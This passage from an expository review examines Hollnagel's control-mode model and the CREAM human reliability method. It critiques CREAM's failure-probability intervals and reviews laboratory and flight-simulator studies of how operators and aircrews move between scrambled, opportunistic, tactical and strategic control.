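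| Crew collaboration | Very efficient | Efficient or inefficient | Deficient | Deficient: reduces |

One condition improves her reliability and four reduce it. Hollnagel's chart is a grid of these two counts, on which he marked a region for each mode. One against four puts her in the opportunistic region, if the analyst leaves aside some adjustments for conditions that affect each other. Bedford and Bayley give these intervals for the probability that an action fails:

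| Mode | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 0.000005 | 0.01 | 2,000 |
| Tactical | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Opportunistic | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Scrambled | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The night-shift operator's chance of failure is therefore between 0.01 and 0.5. If the same pump fails on the day shift, a colleague can look after the second unit and the fitters are at work, so the time of day, the crew and the number of goals no longer count against her. Only the available time does, and the card still counts in her favour. On the chart, this combination corresponds to tactical control, with a failure probability between 0.001 and 0.1.

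The intervals alone do not establish that the day shift is safer, though an analyst could reasonably say so. Both intervals contain every value from 0.01 to 0.1. If her true chance of failure is 0.02 at night and 0.08 by day, each figure fits its mode, but she is four times as likely to fail by day, in the better mode. Every probability in the two middle modes also falls in another mode. Tactical values up to 0.01 are also strategic, and the rest are also opportunistic. Opportunistic values above 0.1 are also scrambled. Only a probability below 0.001 or above 0.5 belongs to a single mode.

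### What the count leaves out

Counting gives every condition the same weight. Suppose the operator has a minute before the reactor trips, but the organisation, working conditions, displays, procedures, training and crew all have the best possible rating. Six conditions improve her reliability and one reduces it, which puts her in strategic control. The 1993 model would more likely predict scrambled control, because she has no time to use these advantages.

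The analyst also rates the available time from outside, not as the operator perceives it, so an operator who wrongly thinks she has run out of time gets the same rating as one who judges it correctly. The number of imposed goals is easier to rate because the analyst can determine it in advance.

The conditions are not independent either. At night there are fewer people on site, so each has more to look after and less help. In the invented case, the analyst counts poor staffing at least twice, once under crew collaboration and once under goals. Hollnagel recognised that conditions influence one another, and the basic method has rules for changing a condition's rating when enough related conditions point the same way. Bedford and Bayley found that these rules can move the number of goals to an "improving" level that the method does not give that condition, so they left it at "no significant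 effect".

Successive actions can also depend on each other. Bedford and Bayley point out that, once the analyst has fixed the ratings, CREAM treats failures at different tasks as independent, although a failed first action leaves less time for the second. An analyst can allow for this by rating the conditions again after the first failure, but has to remember to do so.

Bedford and Bayley also worked out the mode for all 31,104 combinations of ratings. Of these, 52% gave tactical control, 37% opportunistic, about 7% scrambled and 4% strategic. This shows how easily the method assigns tactical control, which matters when judging the studies that report it. The shares do not measure how often people work in each mode, because real workplaces do not produce every combination equally often.

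### Where the numbers came from

*Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission* (Reer, 2008) reports that Hollnagel based the four intervals on what he called commonly accepted estimates in the existing literature. The extended version draws on earlier methods, including the step-by-step technique that Dougherty had criticised. Reer found no detailed account of how Hollnagel derived the figures from these sources, so others cannot repeat the derivation. Hollnagel presented the figures as first approximations to demonstrate the method.

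In the extended version, the analyst assigns each step of a task to observation, interpretation, planning or execution, then picks the most likely of 13 types of failure. Each type has a basic probability, which the analyst multiplies by weights for the nine conditions. The choice of type can matter more than the conditions. In Reer's example, a faulty diagnosis has a basic probability of 0.2 and a decision error has 0.01. If the night-shift analyst thinks the operator would most likely misread why the flow has dropped, the basic probability is 20 times higher than if the analyst thinks she would understand the fault but choose the wrong response.

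Bedford and Bayley compared the two versions by checking, for each combination of ratings, whether the extended method's 13 probabilities fell inside the interval for the mode assigned by the basic method. All 13 did so in less than 1% of the combinations. When they picked a combination and a failure type at random, the probability fell inside the interval almost 70% of the time. All 13 rarely fit partly because the most likely observation failure is 70 times as probable as the least likely, and the weights multiply both equally, while the opportunistic interval spans only a factor of 50 and the scrambled one a factor of 10. The intervals are therefore too narrow to agree with Hollnagel's detailed method, and also too wide to distinguish neighbouring modes. Bedford and Bayley recommended treating the two versions as distinct methods. They also proposed a replacement for the basic one that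 halved the uncertainty on average. The work was published in a journal as Bedford, Bayley and Revie (2013), *Screening, sensitivity, and uncertainty for the CREAM method of Human Reliability Analysis*.

Reer nevertheless liked the scale of modes. He thought that a few ordered levels, with explicit guidance for choosing among them, helped analysts turn a description of the work into a number. His main objection was that CREAM assumes a single, normal set of conditions. He mentioned an exploratory extension that assigns probabilities to the ratings themselves, such as 0.7 for day and 0.3 for night. If the operator's chance of failure were 0.02 by day and 0.1 at night, the overall chance would be 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.044. About two thirds of the failures would then happen at night, which a single rating for "normal" conditions would hide.

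### Trials and adaptations

*A Simulator Study of CREAM to Predict Cognitive Errors* (2003) describes a test of CREAM's predictions at the Halden reactor project in Norway. The researchers predicted the most likely type of error at several points in two difficult fault scenarios and ran each scenario 15 times in a simulator with different operators. People with no previous knowledge of the experiment scored the recordings. Some predictions were right, but the results were weaker than those of an earlier Halden study, and the researchers concluded that the method needed further development. The study tested predictions of the type of error, not its probability, so even a good result would not have confirmed the four intervals.

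*A French Experiment About CREAM* (Fauchille and Roisin, 2016) describes a trial in which the French nuclear safety institute IRSN used CREAM to recalculate the probabilities of about ten possible human failures that analysts had already assessed with other methods. The results had the same order of magnitude. This supports CREAM only weakly, because the other methods also give estimates rather than observed failure rates, and CREAM takes some of its figures from the same literature.

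In the trial, colleagues who assessed the same case sometimes chose different ratings. Alarms often ring in a control room, for example, and the method does not specify how loud or frequent they must be before working conditions become "incompatible". The institute therefore wrote a guide with default ratings and required analysts to justify any departure from them. It then used CREAM for about thirty possible failures to stop a hydrogen leak. Where the time was obviously too short, the analysts set the probability to 1. The other results ranged from 0.0012 to 0.48. Setting the probability to 1 is a sensible way to deal with the problem of equal weights, but it relies on the analyst's judgement rather than the count.

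Other researchers have adapted the method to their own fields. Hollnagel's page on CREAM lists versions for traffic accidents and accidents at sea. *A new hybrid approach to human error probability quantification* reworks the calculation for shipping and compares the results with data from Shanghai's coastal waters, which is a better check than agreement between methods. Tan, Li and Cheng (2024) changed the nine conditions to suit single-pilot airliners and applied them to an engine failure. Their calculation gave tactical control, which they considered realistic, but this is weak evidence for their version because more than half of all combinations in the original method lead to that mode.

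### Why Hollnagel called it obsolete

In a 2012 disclaimer in *CREAM*, Hollnagel calls the method obsolete from his point of view and gives three reasons. It concentrates on how actions fail, when it should look at how performance varies, including when it goes well. It examines only one part of the system, the people. And it indirectly supports the concept of "error", which he regards as theoretically empty. He adds that talking about the reliability of "cognitive processes" was a misleading oversimplification, and attributes it to the thinking behind probabilistic risk assessment.

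Hollnagel said that CREAM could have been the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) if he had known more at the time. FRAM describes how the functions of a whole system vary and affect one another, and it does not start from human failures.

All three reasons are objections to the question the intervals were meant to answer, not to their accuracy, so better data would not have changed Hollnagel's mind. Nor do they count against the four modes, which he had defined five years earlier without any probabilities. Woltjer and colleagues note that in 2022 he still described cognitive systems engineering, the approach built around the control model, as very much relevant, while again calling CREAM obsolete. The modes can therefore still describe how a person chooses actions, but the claim that someone in opportunistic control fails between 1% and 50% of the time has little support beyond the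 estimates Hollnagel collected in 1998.

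## Laboratory tests of the modes, 2001 to 2012

Hollnagel took CREAM's probabilities from older literature, but researchers can test the four modes by watching people work. Four groups did so between 2001 and 2012, studying teams that ran a simulated gas network, people who controlled a changing process under time pressure, students who rescheduled flights, and fire officers who practised crisis management. Most groups reported support for the model, but each tested only part of it, and their findings depend heavily on how they decided which mode people were in.

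### A gas network with four areas

In 2001 Stanton and colleagues published what they considered the first independent test of the model. They recruited 96 people, about three quarters of them students, and formed 24 teams of four. Each team ran a simulated gas network, with each member looking after one of its four areas. Gas entered each area at a constant rate through a regulator, but customer demand could change at any moment, and members learned of a change only after it happened. They could then draw on a storage tank, use the reserve held under pressure in the pipes, or let in more gas.

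The pressure had to stay between 10 and 38 bar, and the stock at the end of the day had to match the stock at the start. Changes to the total flow into the network carried heavy financial penalties, so when one area needed more gas, it was best for another to take less at the same time. The members could arrange this only by coordinating.

The researchers varied where team members sat and which display they used. In half of the teams, the members sat in one room, while in the other half they worked in separate rooms with a video link and telephones. Half of the teams used a display with pictures of the valve, the pipes and the storage tank. The others saw a hexagon whose shape changed as six figures, such as the lowest pressure, moved away from their ideal values. Six teams worked under each of the four combinations. After an hour of training, the teams worked for about an hour.

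One of the researchers then watched the recordings and assigned each minute to a mode. The table shows how often the teams moved between each pair of modes, in either direction.

| Pair of modes | Moves to the lower mode | Moves to the higher mode |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical (neighbours) | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic (neighbours) | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled (neighbours) | 44 | 45 |
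| Strategic and opportunistic | 2 | 0 |
| Tactical and scrambled | 3 | 0 |
| Strategic and scrambled | 0 | 0 |

The teams changed mode 280 times, or roughly once every five minutes per team. All but five of these changes were to a neighbouring mode, and well over half of all changes were between tactical and opportunistic control. If the teams had moved at random, but entered each mode as often as they actually did, about 60 changes would have skipped a mode instead of five. Stanton and colleagues concluded that people move through the modes in order, as Hollnagel had predicted.

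Mistakes in the coding could have made the pattern look more orderly than it was. If the researcher wrongly labelled one minute opportunistic in the middle of a long tactical spell, this would add two changes to the table, both between neighbouring modes. Neighbouring modes are the easiest to confuse, so most mistakes would be of this kind.

To check the coding, a second researcher independently coded three of the 24 recordings, chosen at random. The two sets of codes had a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.793, where 1 is the maximum. Rho measures whether the coders ranked the minutes in a similar order, not whether they gave them the same labels. If one coder had always chosen the mode one level above the other's choice, such as tactical instead of opportunistic, rho would still have been 1, although they never agreed on a label. The check therefore supports the ranking of the minutes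 better than the label on any particular minute.

It is also unclear how strictly the model predicts that people move only between neighbouring modes. Stanton and colleagues say in their introduction that people may go directly from tactical to scrambled control, but in their results they count three such moves as contrary to the model. The timing condition also allows sudden drops, like that of the pump operator with the slow temperature reading. Jumps may therefore have been rare because of how quickly trouble developed in this network. Stanton and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why no team moved directly between strategic and scrambled control, but add that their coding scheme may also be the reason.

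The teams also left strategic control 19 times and returned to it only five times, whereas they left tactical control 95 times and entered it 94 times. Recorded departures from a mode can exceed recorded arrivals only if teams start in that mode or enter it after a silent spell, which the researchers recorded separately as "no interaction". Many teams therefore seem to have started in strategic control, lost it and not regained it. Stanton and colleagues reject the idea that the teams gradually deteriorated. Their view fits the three lower modes, between which teams moved up about as often as down, but not strategic control.

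### Teams that worked together and apart

Working in separate rooms put teams in lower modes, although the effect depended on the display. With the hexagon, separated teams spent less time in tactical control than teams in one room. With the pictures, they spent more time in scrambled control. Both differences were large for groups of only six teams. When each separated team is compared with each team that sat together, the difference goes in the same direction in all but two or three of the 36 pairs. When teams sat together, the choice of display made no significant difference.

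The recordings suggest why. At the start of some sessions, members of separated teams said nothing to each other for several minutes, and they tended to make decisions alone. The hexagon showed only the predicted state of the network at the end of the day, so it required more planning, but it also gave people less to read and so more time to plan. The separated teams did not use this time. After a few steps they found the hexagon badly out of shape and reacted to that. In the teams that sat together, some members began to coordinate while others worked out the numbers, and people quickly helped colleagues who had misunderstood something.

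The best team sat together, used the hexagon and planned constantly. Otherwise, Stanton and colleagues give no figures linking the modes to how well the teams balanced the network. They explicitly assume that tactical control is better than scrambled control. The study therefore shows that separation changes how teams work, but not that it worsens their results.

The study also does not test what causes the modes. All the teams had the same objectives and about the same amount of time, and the researchers did not vary predictability. Separation may have affected the modes through Hollnagel's factors, since it is harder to foresee what unseen colleagues will do with the flow, and a telephone call takes longer than speaking across a room. But the researchers measured neither predictability nor time, and the effect may instead have arisen because people talk less over a video link.

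Stanton and Ashleigh's earlier study of real control rooms also suggests that team organisation matters. Teams with a hierarchy spent more time reacting to the system than teams without one. However, the study used categories other than the four modes, and because it compared existing teams, the hierarchical ones may have differed in other ways too.

### Flights to reschedule in three to eighteen minutes

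Time is the most important factor in the model. In *Time in the Control of a Dynamic Environment* (2004), Jobidon, Rousseau and Breton examined time pressure and how people estimate the time available and the time required. According to Feigh and colleagues, Jobidon's team concluded that time pressure, and the lower modes that go with it, lead to poorer performance.

The model predicts this, but the result does not show whether the mode itself harms performance. Having less time to act could lower performance even if the mode made no difference. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare people in different modes under the same time limit.

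In an experiment presented in 2005, Feigh and colleagues asked 16 undergraduates without airline experience to manage a small airline with four airports, four aircraft and 12 to 16 flights. In each run, bad weather or a maintenance problem disrupted the schedule. The students had to find a solution that stranded as few passengers as possible and followed some simple rules, such as ending all flights by midnight. After a training run, each student did four runs, with time limits of 3, 8, 13 and 18 minutes. The researchers varied the order of the limits so that practice would not favour any one of them.

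After each run, the students rated the mode they had used for most of it on a scale from 1 to 10, with scrambled control at 1, opportunistic at 4, tactical at 7 and strategic at 10. They had read Hollnagel's descriptions of the modes beforehand.

Students rated their control lower with 3 minutes than with 13 or 18, but the ratings for 8, 13 and 18 minutes did not differ significantly. This roughly fits the timing condition, since extra minutes need not change the mode once there is enough time to evaluate, choose and act. With only 16 students, though, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences. The ratings also varied with the particular disruption, so time was not the only influence.

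The students could also ask for extra information that was helpful but not essential, and each request took time, as a call to the maintenance department would. Students with more time asked for more of it, and the correlation with the time limit was 0.65. This is better evidence for the effect of time than the ratings are, because it does not depend on how the students described themselves. The speed of their mouse clicks was not a useful indicator of the mode.

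Higher modes did not reliably bring better results. The researchers ranked each solution from 1 (best) to 6 (invalid or incomplete). The ranks did not differ significantly across the four modes overall, and in pairwise comparisons only scrambled and opportunistic control differed. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% threshold gives about a one in four chance of at least one false difference, so this result is weak evidence that the mode affects performance.

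### The mode that fits the time

Feigh and colleagues found that some poor solutions came from students who called their control scrambled, and others from students who rated themselves opportunistic with 8 minutes or tactical with 3 or 13 minutes. They inferred that people perform best in the mode that fits the circumstances, including the time available. On this view, a student who tries to plan carefully in 3 minutes may do worse than one who takes the first workable solution.

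As an invented example, suppose a student needs 50 seconds to work out each new schedule and 30 seconds to write down the answer. Comparing four schedules then takes 230 seconds, so with a limit of 3 minutes the student runs out of time and hands in nothing. Another student, who accepts the first schedule that works, finishes in 80 seconds with a mediocre answer, which is still better than none. With a limit of 18 minutes, the student who compares four schedules finishes with about 14 minutes to spare and probably has the better schedule.

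The same reasoning could explain an odd result from earlier research, in which people sometimes made worse decisions when they had more time. People given a longer limit may attempt a plan they cannot finish, whereas a shorter limit would have kept them to a simple method. Feigh and colleagues cite an experiment by Johnson, Kuchar and Oman (2002) in which participants sometimes seemed to switch to such ambitious behaviour without having time for it, and suspect these participants misjudged how much time they had.

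The airline data fit this idea only loosely, though it is plausible. Nobody decided beforehand which mode suited which time limit, so any poor solution can be called a mismatch afterwards. If 18 minutes was enough for tactical control, 13 minutes should have been too, yet some of the tactical solutions at 13 minutes were poor. Those students may have planned too ambitiously, or just badly.

Researchers could test whether the mode has to fit the available time by telling some students to compare several schedules and others to take the first that works, then testing each group with limits of 3 and 18 minutes. If the mode does have to fit the time, the first group should do better than the second with 18 minutes and worse with 3. If one group did better at both limits, the idea would be wrong, at least for this task.

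A later study, *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich, 2026), found that planned control was associated with better performance when people had ample mental resources and the task was complex. Performance fell when people chose planned control despite feeling short of those resources. The study compared the same people across conditions, so differences in ability between people can't easily explain the results. But the findings concern the match between the mode and a person's felt mental capacity, not the time available.

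If the idea is right, people should be taught to judge how much time they have and choose a mode to suit it, rather than trained always to aim for strategic control. Feigh and colleagues also considered a decision aid with a different display for each mode. The computer could not tell when to switch displays, because the mouse clicks did not reveal the user's mode. The researchers suggested that users might switch the display themselves, since the students had been able to rate their own mode.

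### Rated workload and a sudden change

The students also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, so Feigh and colleagues could check whether the modes are only new labels for workload. Scrambled control, for example, might be just another name for being overloaded. The index is a widely used questionnaire with six scales, on which people rate the mental demand, physical demand and time pressure they felt, their effort, their frustration and how well they thought they had done.

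Ratings of mental demand, physical demand and effort did not predict the mode. The researchers concluded that the mode is more than a direct consequence of workload. This fits the pump example, where the operator who has over an hour and considers the next day's production may work as hard as the one surrounded by alarms, though their control is very different. Still, a sample of 16 students is too small to rule out a modest connection between workload and mode.

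The finding for time pressure is less clear. In their results, Feigh and colleagues list it among the ratings that helped to predict the mode, but in the discussion they say that only frustration and rated performance did. Of the six scales, time pressure comes closest to Hollnagel's subjectively available time, so finding no connection between it and the mode would be evidence against the model. The version in the results is more favourable to the model. The time limits strongly affected the ratings of time pressure, as one would expect if felt time depends partly on clock time.

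The students' knowledge of their results might also explain the connection with frustration and rated performance. They wrote down their solution and the number of stranded passengers before they rated anything, so they knew roughly how they had done. A student who had stranded many passengers might have called the whole run scrambled out of disappointment, and the mode rating would then partly measure satisfaction with the result. An observer who coded the mode during the run, without knowing the result, would avoid this problem.

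The last run tested a sudden change: two minutes into the eight-minute run, the students learned that an aircraft had to divert because of a bomb threat. Ten of the 16 reported that they had changed mode during the run, but neither the mode ratings nor performance differed significantly from those in the other runs. The news affected the mental demand, time pressure and frustration the students reported. In another analysis, which also included the time limit and the extra information, the sudden change helped to predict the mode, so the evidence for an effect on mode is weak and somewhat inconsistent.

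The design also makes any effect hard to interpret. The researchers always put this run last, so that the students would not expect surprises in the others. By then the students had done five runs, and practice may have offset some of the disruption. A diversion also makes the schedule less predictable, adds a problem and uses up time, so even a strong effect would not have shown which of these mattered.

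### Fire officers in a staff exercise

In 2010, Palmqvist and colleagues tried out their protocol on 22 experienced Swedish firefighters who were training for more senior posts. The firefighters formed two groups of 11, each acting as a commanding staff, a team in a distant office that supports the officer in charge at an accident. The groups got their information by telephone or radio. Both groups first handled a plane crash with 85 passengers, in a session of about an hour, and then an accident with a lorry carrying hazardous goods, in a session of about two hours.

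For each five-minute interval of the recordings, an evaluator noted how much information the team sought, whether it compared alternatives, whether it followed a procedure, and whether something like a ringing telephone interrupted its plans. After each exercise, the team together answered a questionnaire about two or three longer periods of the session. The evaluator translated every observation and answer into a vote for one or more modes, and the mode with the most votes was chosen after the votes were adjusted to give the observations and the questionnaire equal weight.

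Palmqvist and colleagues show the calculation for two successive intervals of the plane crash, with these totals for the first group:

| Interval | Scrambled | Opportunistic | Tactical | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes 25 to 30 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Minutes 30 to 35 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The protocol therefore classified the team as being in opportunistic control and then in scrambled control. The questionnaire answers were the same for both intervals, so the change came entirely from the observations. In the second interval, the evaluator saw that the team sought no information, which counts as a vote for scrambled control. The evaluator could not observe whether the team compared alternatives, so the votes for opportunistic control from the first interval were absent from the second.

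The result depends heavily on how the evaluator interpreted one pause. Palmqvist and colleagues admit that they found it hard to distinguish "no information seeking" from "not observed". If the evaluator had marked the second interval as "not observed", the score for scrambled control would have dropped by 0.25 to 0.31, and the five minutes would have counted as tactical control, which scored 0.45. Nobody coded the recordings a second time to check the evaluator's judgement.

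In the plane crash, the first group mostly worked in opportunistic control, with three scrambled intervals and one tactical one. It once dropped directly from tactical to scrambled control. The second group stayed in tactical control throughout. In the lorry accident, both groups were mainly tactical. The instructors thought the second group did better overall, and the teams themselves felt they had done better in the second session. This agreement is encouraging, but Palmqvist and colleagues did not compare the modes with an independent measure of success, such as how quickly the teams completed their tasks.

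Several things could explain the first group's low modes in the plane crash exercise. It was their first exercise, and they had another hour of lectures before the second. The questionnaire was also in English, and the participants struggled to understand it until someone translated it on the spot. The other three sessions used a Swedish version. Since the answers counted for at least half of the result, misunderstandings could have lowered it.

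The researchers did not keep the pressure constant either. The people who played the outside world wanted the participants to feel stressed, so they sent stressful information more often when a team was coping well. The second group may have faced a harder exercise than the first, in which case the difference between the groups was larger than it looks. But because a team's performance influenced the pressure it was under, the study cannot show how pressure influences performance.

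Palmqvist and colleagues considered the results consistent with Hollnagel's expectation that people mostly work in opportunistic and tactical control and seldom in scrambled or strategic control. But the scoring rules make this outcome more likely, because they always count following a procedure as a vote for tactical rather than strategic control, even if the team chose the procedure after weighing several others.

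The researchers also saw support for the model in the fact that teams that lost control went into opportunistic or scrambled control. But the protocol identifies a loss of control by this drop, so almost no other result was possible. An answer that there was not enough time, or that the team could not predict how the situation would develop, also counts as a vote for a lower mode, as does a small number of stated goals. These data therefore cannot test whether time, predictability and goals cause the mode.

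The table lists what the researchers varied in each of the four studies and how this relates to the model's three factors.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Time, predictability or number of goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanton and colleagues | Type of display, and working together or apart | None directly |
| Jobidon, Rousseau and Breton | Time pressure | Time |
| Feigh and colleagues | Time limit, and a sudden diversion in the last run | Time; the diversion combined all three |
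| Palmqvist and colleagues | Nothing systematically | None |

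## How airline crews keep or regain planned control

The teams in the gas network experiment often rose from opportunistic to tactical control, but the researchers did not examine why. Flight simulators are better suited to studying this, because every crew meets the same failures and a recording shows how each one responded. Pilots rehearse failures throughout their careers, but Casner and colleagues (2013, cited by Woltjer and colleagues) found that they had difficulty, and differed greatly from one another, when an abnormal event came unexpectedly and in a different way from their routine training.

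### Three failures during one landing

Woltjer and colleagues analysed recordings of 12 airline crews, each a captain and a first officer, who flew a Boeing 747 simulator at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The scenario began near the end of a long-haul flight. The wind strengthened and shifted during the final approach, so every crew had to abandon the landing and climb away.

During the climb, the autopilot stopped following the heading the crew had selected. The fault was subtle, and the crew had to steer by hand to overcome it. Then birds struck the aircraft. Engine 1 failed, and engines 3 and 4 surged and stalled, meaning the airflow through them kept breaking down, until the crew reduced their thrust. The crew could then stabilise the aircraft and choose whether to go straight back to the runway or first work out what was wrong.

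The autopilot fault caused little trouble because three crews had already switched the autopilot off and the others noticed the problem fairly quickly. Crew 6, which had been flying by hand, switched the autopilot on during the second approach to reduce its workload, then checked how well it was working. Crews 10 and 12 switched the autopilot off after encountering the fault and never reconsidered, probably because they no longer trusted it. They therefore had to do more of the flying themselves.

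### Nine crews, their modes and their scores

Three aviation industry experts scored the crews against a list of desirable actions, with one point for each. Seven actions concerned the engines, such as reducing thrust on the surging ones, saying aloud that they were surging, and running the right checklists. Eight concerned the second approach, including reviewing the aircraft's condition, asking for weather and runway information, and deciding not to land with a tailwind.

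Two of the researchers assigned the control modes separately. They judged from the recordings how much time a crew seemed to feel it had, how thoroughly it evaluated what happened, and whether it acted on predictions, plans, habit or chance. They then used the 2005 table to choose a mode. Because analysis time was limited, they did this for only nine crews, five from near the bottom of the expert scores and four from near the top.

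| Crew | Mode while managing the engines | Score | Mode during the second approach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 63% |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0% |
| 5 | Between scrambled and opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 38% |
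| 6 | Between tactical and strategic | 71% | Between strategic and tactical | 75% |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |

Crew 6, which had the highest engine score, evaluated the engines, acted, evaluated again, acted again and then reviewed what it had done. Crew 5 discussed the engines at length without establishing their condition or reaching a decision, which left it too little time to act. Crew 12 acted at once and evaluated very little. As a result, Crews 5 and 12 both ended up in or near scrambled control.

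Crews 1, 8 and 10 each carried out four of the seven desirable actions, but in different modes. Crew 1 evaluated the situation in detail and worked from plans and experience, which is tactical control. Crew 8 acted quickly, with little discussion, on whatever it associated with the immediate signs, which is opportunistic control. Crew 10 was mostly in strategic control. One reason for the equal scores may be that two of the seven points were for actions that pilots memorize so they can do them without thinking. A crew that relies on habit can earn those points as easily as a crew that plans.

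Overall, crews in higher control modes scored higher. The three crews that were mainly in tactical or strategic control while managing the engines averaged 62%, against 33% for the other six. During the second approach, the six crews mainly in those modes averaged 63%, against 25% for the other three. Woltjer and colleagues conclude that tactical and strategic control correspond to desirable performance.

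The size of these differences is less reliable than their direction. The researchers chose crews with high and low scores and left out the three in between, which makes any link between mode and score look stronger than it would among all 12. To plot the results, they also scored the modes from 1 for scrambled control to 4 for strategic control, with tactical control that had some opportunistic features scored as 2.75. This makes the step from scrambled to opportunistic equal to the step from tactical to strategic, which nobody has shown to be true. The researchers call the scale highly simplified, present the graph only as an illustration and give no statistical tests.

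The modes and the scores are also based partly on the same evidence. When a crew reviews the aircraft's condition and discusses its options, the experts award points and the researchers record a detailed evaluation, which counts towards a higher mode. Running a checklist likewise earns a point and counts as acting on a plan. Woltjer and colleagues describe the two analyses as independent and treat their agreement as a sign that the modes are valid. But independent observers who reward the same behaviour will tend to agree, even if the modes don't help explain why one crew did better than another. A stronger test would compare the modes with something neither group had coded, such as how far the aircraft strayed from its intended path.

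The second approach largely overlapped with the work on the engines, so some crews were in two modes at nearly the same time. Crew 11 handled the engines opportunistically but moved from tactical to strategic control while preparing to land, a difference that assigning one mode to the whole crew would have hidden. It may have planned the landing well at the expense of the engines, on which it scored only 29%.

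### Time that crews made for themselves

Every crew had the same bird strike, yet their control modes ranged from scrambled to strategic. Much of that range came from what the crews decided in the first minutes, which determined how much time they had later. Woltjer and colleagues found that crews generally reached the tactical and strategic modes by creating time, evaluating the situation in detail, and drawing on plans, experience and predictions.

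Crews 1, 6 and 10 created time while they managed the engines. Crew 12 had just enough time while flying parallel to the runway, but it turned towards the runway early and then had too little time for either the engines or the landing. The researchers call this a situation the crew had created itself. Crew 4 also ran out of time after a short turn.

Delaying the turn back to the runway can give a crew time to finish its work. In an invented example, a crew is flying away from the runway at 180 knots, or three nautical miles a minute. If it turns back now, it will land in eight minutes. The engine checklists take five minutes and preparing to land takes six, so the crew is three minutes short. If it flies another six miles before turning, it adds 12 miles, or four minutes, to the flight and has 12 minutes for 11 minutes of work. But it also spends those four extra minutes in the air with one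 dead engine and two damaged ones, so the delay makes sense only if the damaged engines are stable.

The crew therefore has to reduce thrust on the surging engines first, because it can't safely stay in the air until it has done so. Pilots know this action by heart, and it takes only seconds. Once the engines are stable, the crew can stay in the air for some extra minutes and use them to plan. In terms of the timing condition, the quick, habitual action leaves time for a full cycle of evaluating, choosing and acting.

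Having more time was not enough alone. Crew 2 had adequate time to deal with the engines, but it acted by association and carried out only two of the seven desirable actions. During the second approach, crew 4 created just enough time but used it to continue towards the runway, with no discussion and little evaluation, and carried out none of the eight desirable actions. Crew 11 created time and also looked further ahead, and it carried out six.

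The evidence that creating time leads to planned control is also partly circular. The researchers used a crew's apparent sense of time as one of three signs for assigning its mode, so a crew that seemed to have plenty of time was bound to be rated nearer to strategic control. They inferred that sense from the recordings. The project's researchers also interviewed the crews afterwards, but the analysis does not focus on that material. Skill is another possible explanation, since a more experienced crew might both fly a longer path and remember more of the desirable actions. To separate the effect of skill from that of extra time, researchers could tell half of the crews to fly the longer path, regardless of what they would have chosen, and let the other half decide freely.

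### Goals that the researchers could not count

The 2005 table also lists the number of goals, but Woltjer and colleagues did not use it as a main sign of the control mode because they found it hard to measure. As with the layered cockpit tasks, the count depends on what an observer treats as a separate goal.

If researchers who know both the cockpit and the model cannot count goals from a full recording, other researchers are unlikely to do so reliably, which makes one of the model's three main factors hard to test.

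The researchers noted that crew 8 limited its goals to fit the time it had. They could evidently see a crew set a goal aside, even though they could not say how many goals it had left. Recording each goal that a crew explicitly drops or postpones might therefore be more practical than counting all of them. It would miss the goals that a crew forgets, which are probably common in the lower modes.

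### Looking far ahead at an early stage

In a second experiment, ten crews took off from Amsterdam in a simulated Airbus A330, with a line of storms moving towards the airport. About nine minutes into the flight, the oil in one engine began to overheat. Lightning then struck the aircraft, disabling the other engine's thrust lever and making the automatic thrust control unreliable. The experiment's designers had invented this failure, and no manual described it. Other airports had better weather. Amsterdam was more convenient to operate from, but it was about to close and the crews could expect a strong crosswind there.

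The researchers looked at how far ahead the crews planned, but did not assign the four modes to them. They compared the landing decisions of nine crews. Four went to Brussels, four landed at Amsterdam, and one tried twice to land at Amsterdam before going to Brussels.

Soon after the decision to cancel the flight, planning made up 76% of the recorded activities of the crews that landed at Brussels and 52% of those of the crews that landed at Amsterdam. In the five minutes before the final choice of airport, the figures were 88% and 62%. Between these two periods, the researchers counted 23 planning activities for the Brussels crews and 90 for the Amsterdam crews. The Brussels crews had gathered information about the rest of the flight early and reached a decision sooner.

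Some of the Amsterdam crews got stuck on short-term planning. They dealt with the engines, the descent and the nearby weather, and discussed where to land only when they were close to the airport, where the conditions surprised them again. Others chose Amsterdam quickly after checking little more than its weather. The first group planned a great deal but still failed to see the next problem coming, because none of their plans reached as far as the landing. This fits Hollnagel's idea that the event horizon distinguishes the modes.

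The experts' scores favoured the Brussels crews, partly because one of the six points for anticipation was for not landing at Amsterdam. Without that point, the difference is smaller. The four crews that went directly to Brussels earned three to five of the remaining five points, and the other five crews earned two or three. One crew in each group earned three.

Woltjer and colleagues also analysed the crews with Hollnagel's layered model. Across both experiments, the crews that did well moved regularly between its layers, acting on their decisions and reviewing the plan when an instrument reading looked odd. The researchers recommend more training with surprises, especially those involving several failures at once or no clearly suitable procedure. The project also produced "flexible procedures" meant to help crews decide in such situations. Neither experiment tested whether such training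 or procedures bring crews back to planned control.

### Settling for less control at first

Nuclear operators face the same problem. After the Fukushima accident, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority commissioned a review of how people handle surprises, *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*. In it, Paries and Somvang (2017) argue that people who have lost control of a process need to change how they control it before they can regain control. In normal operation, they understand causes and effects in detail and can anticipate events. After a loss of control, they should work from a rough picture of the main threats, protect the most vital functions and build up their understanding from there. Paries and Somvang call this a "control mode shift", though they do not mean a shift between Hollnagel's four modes.

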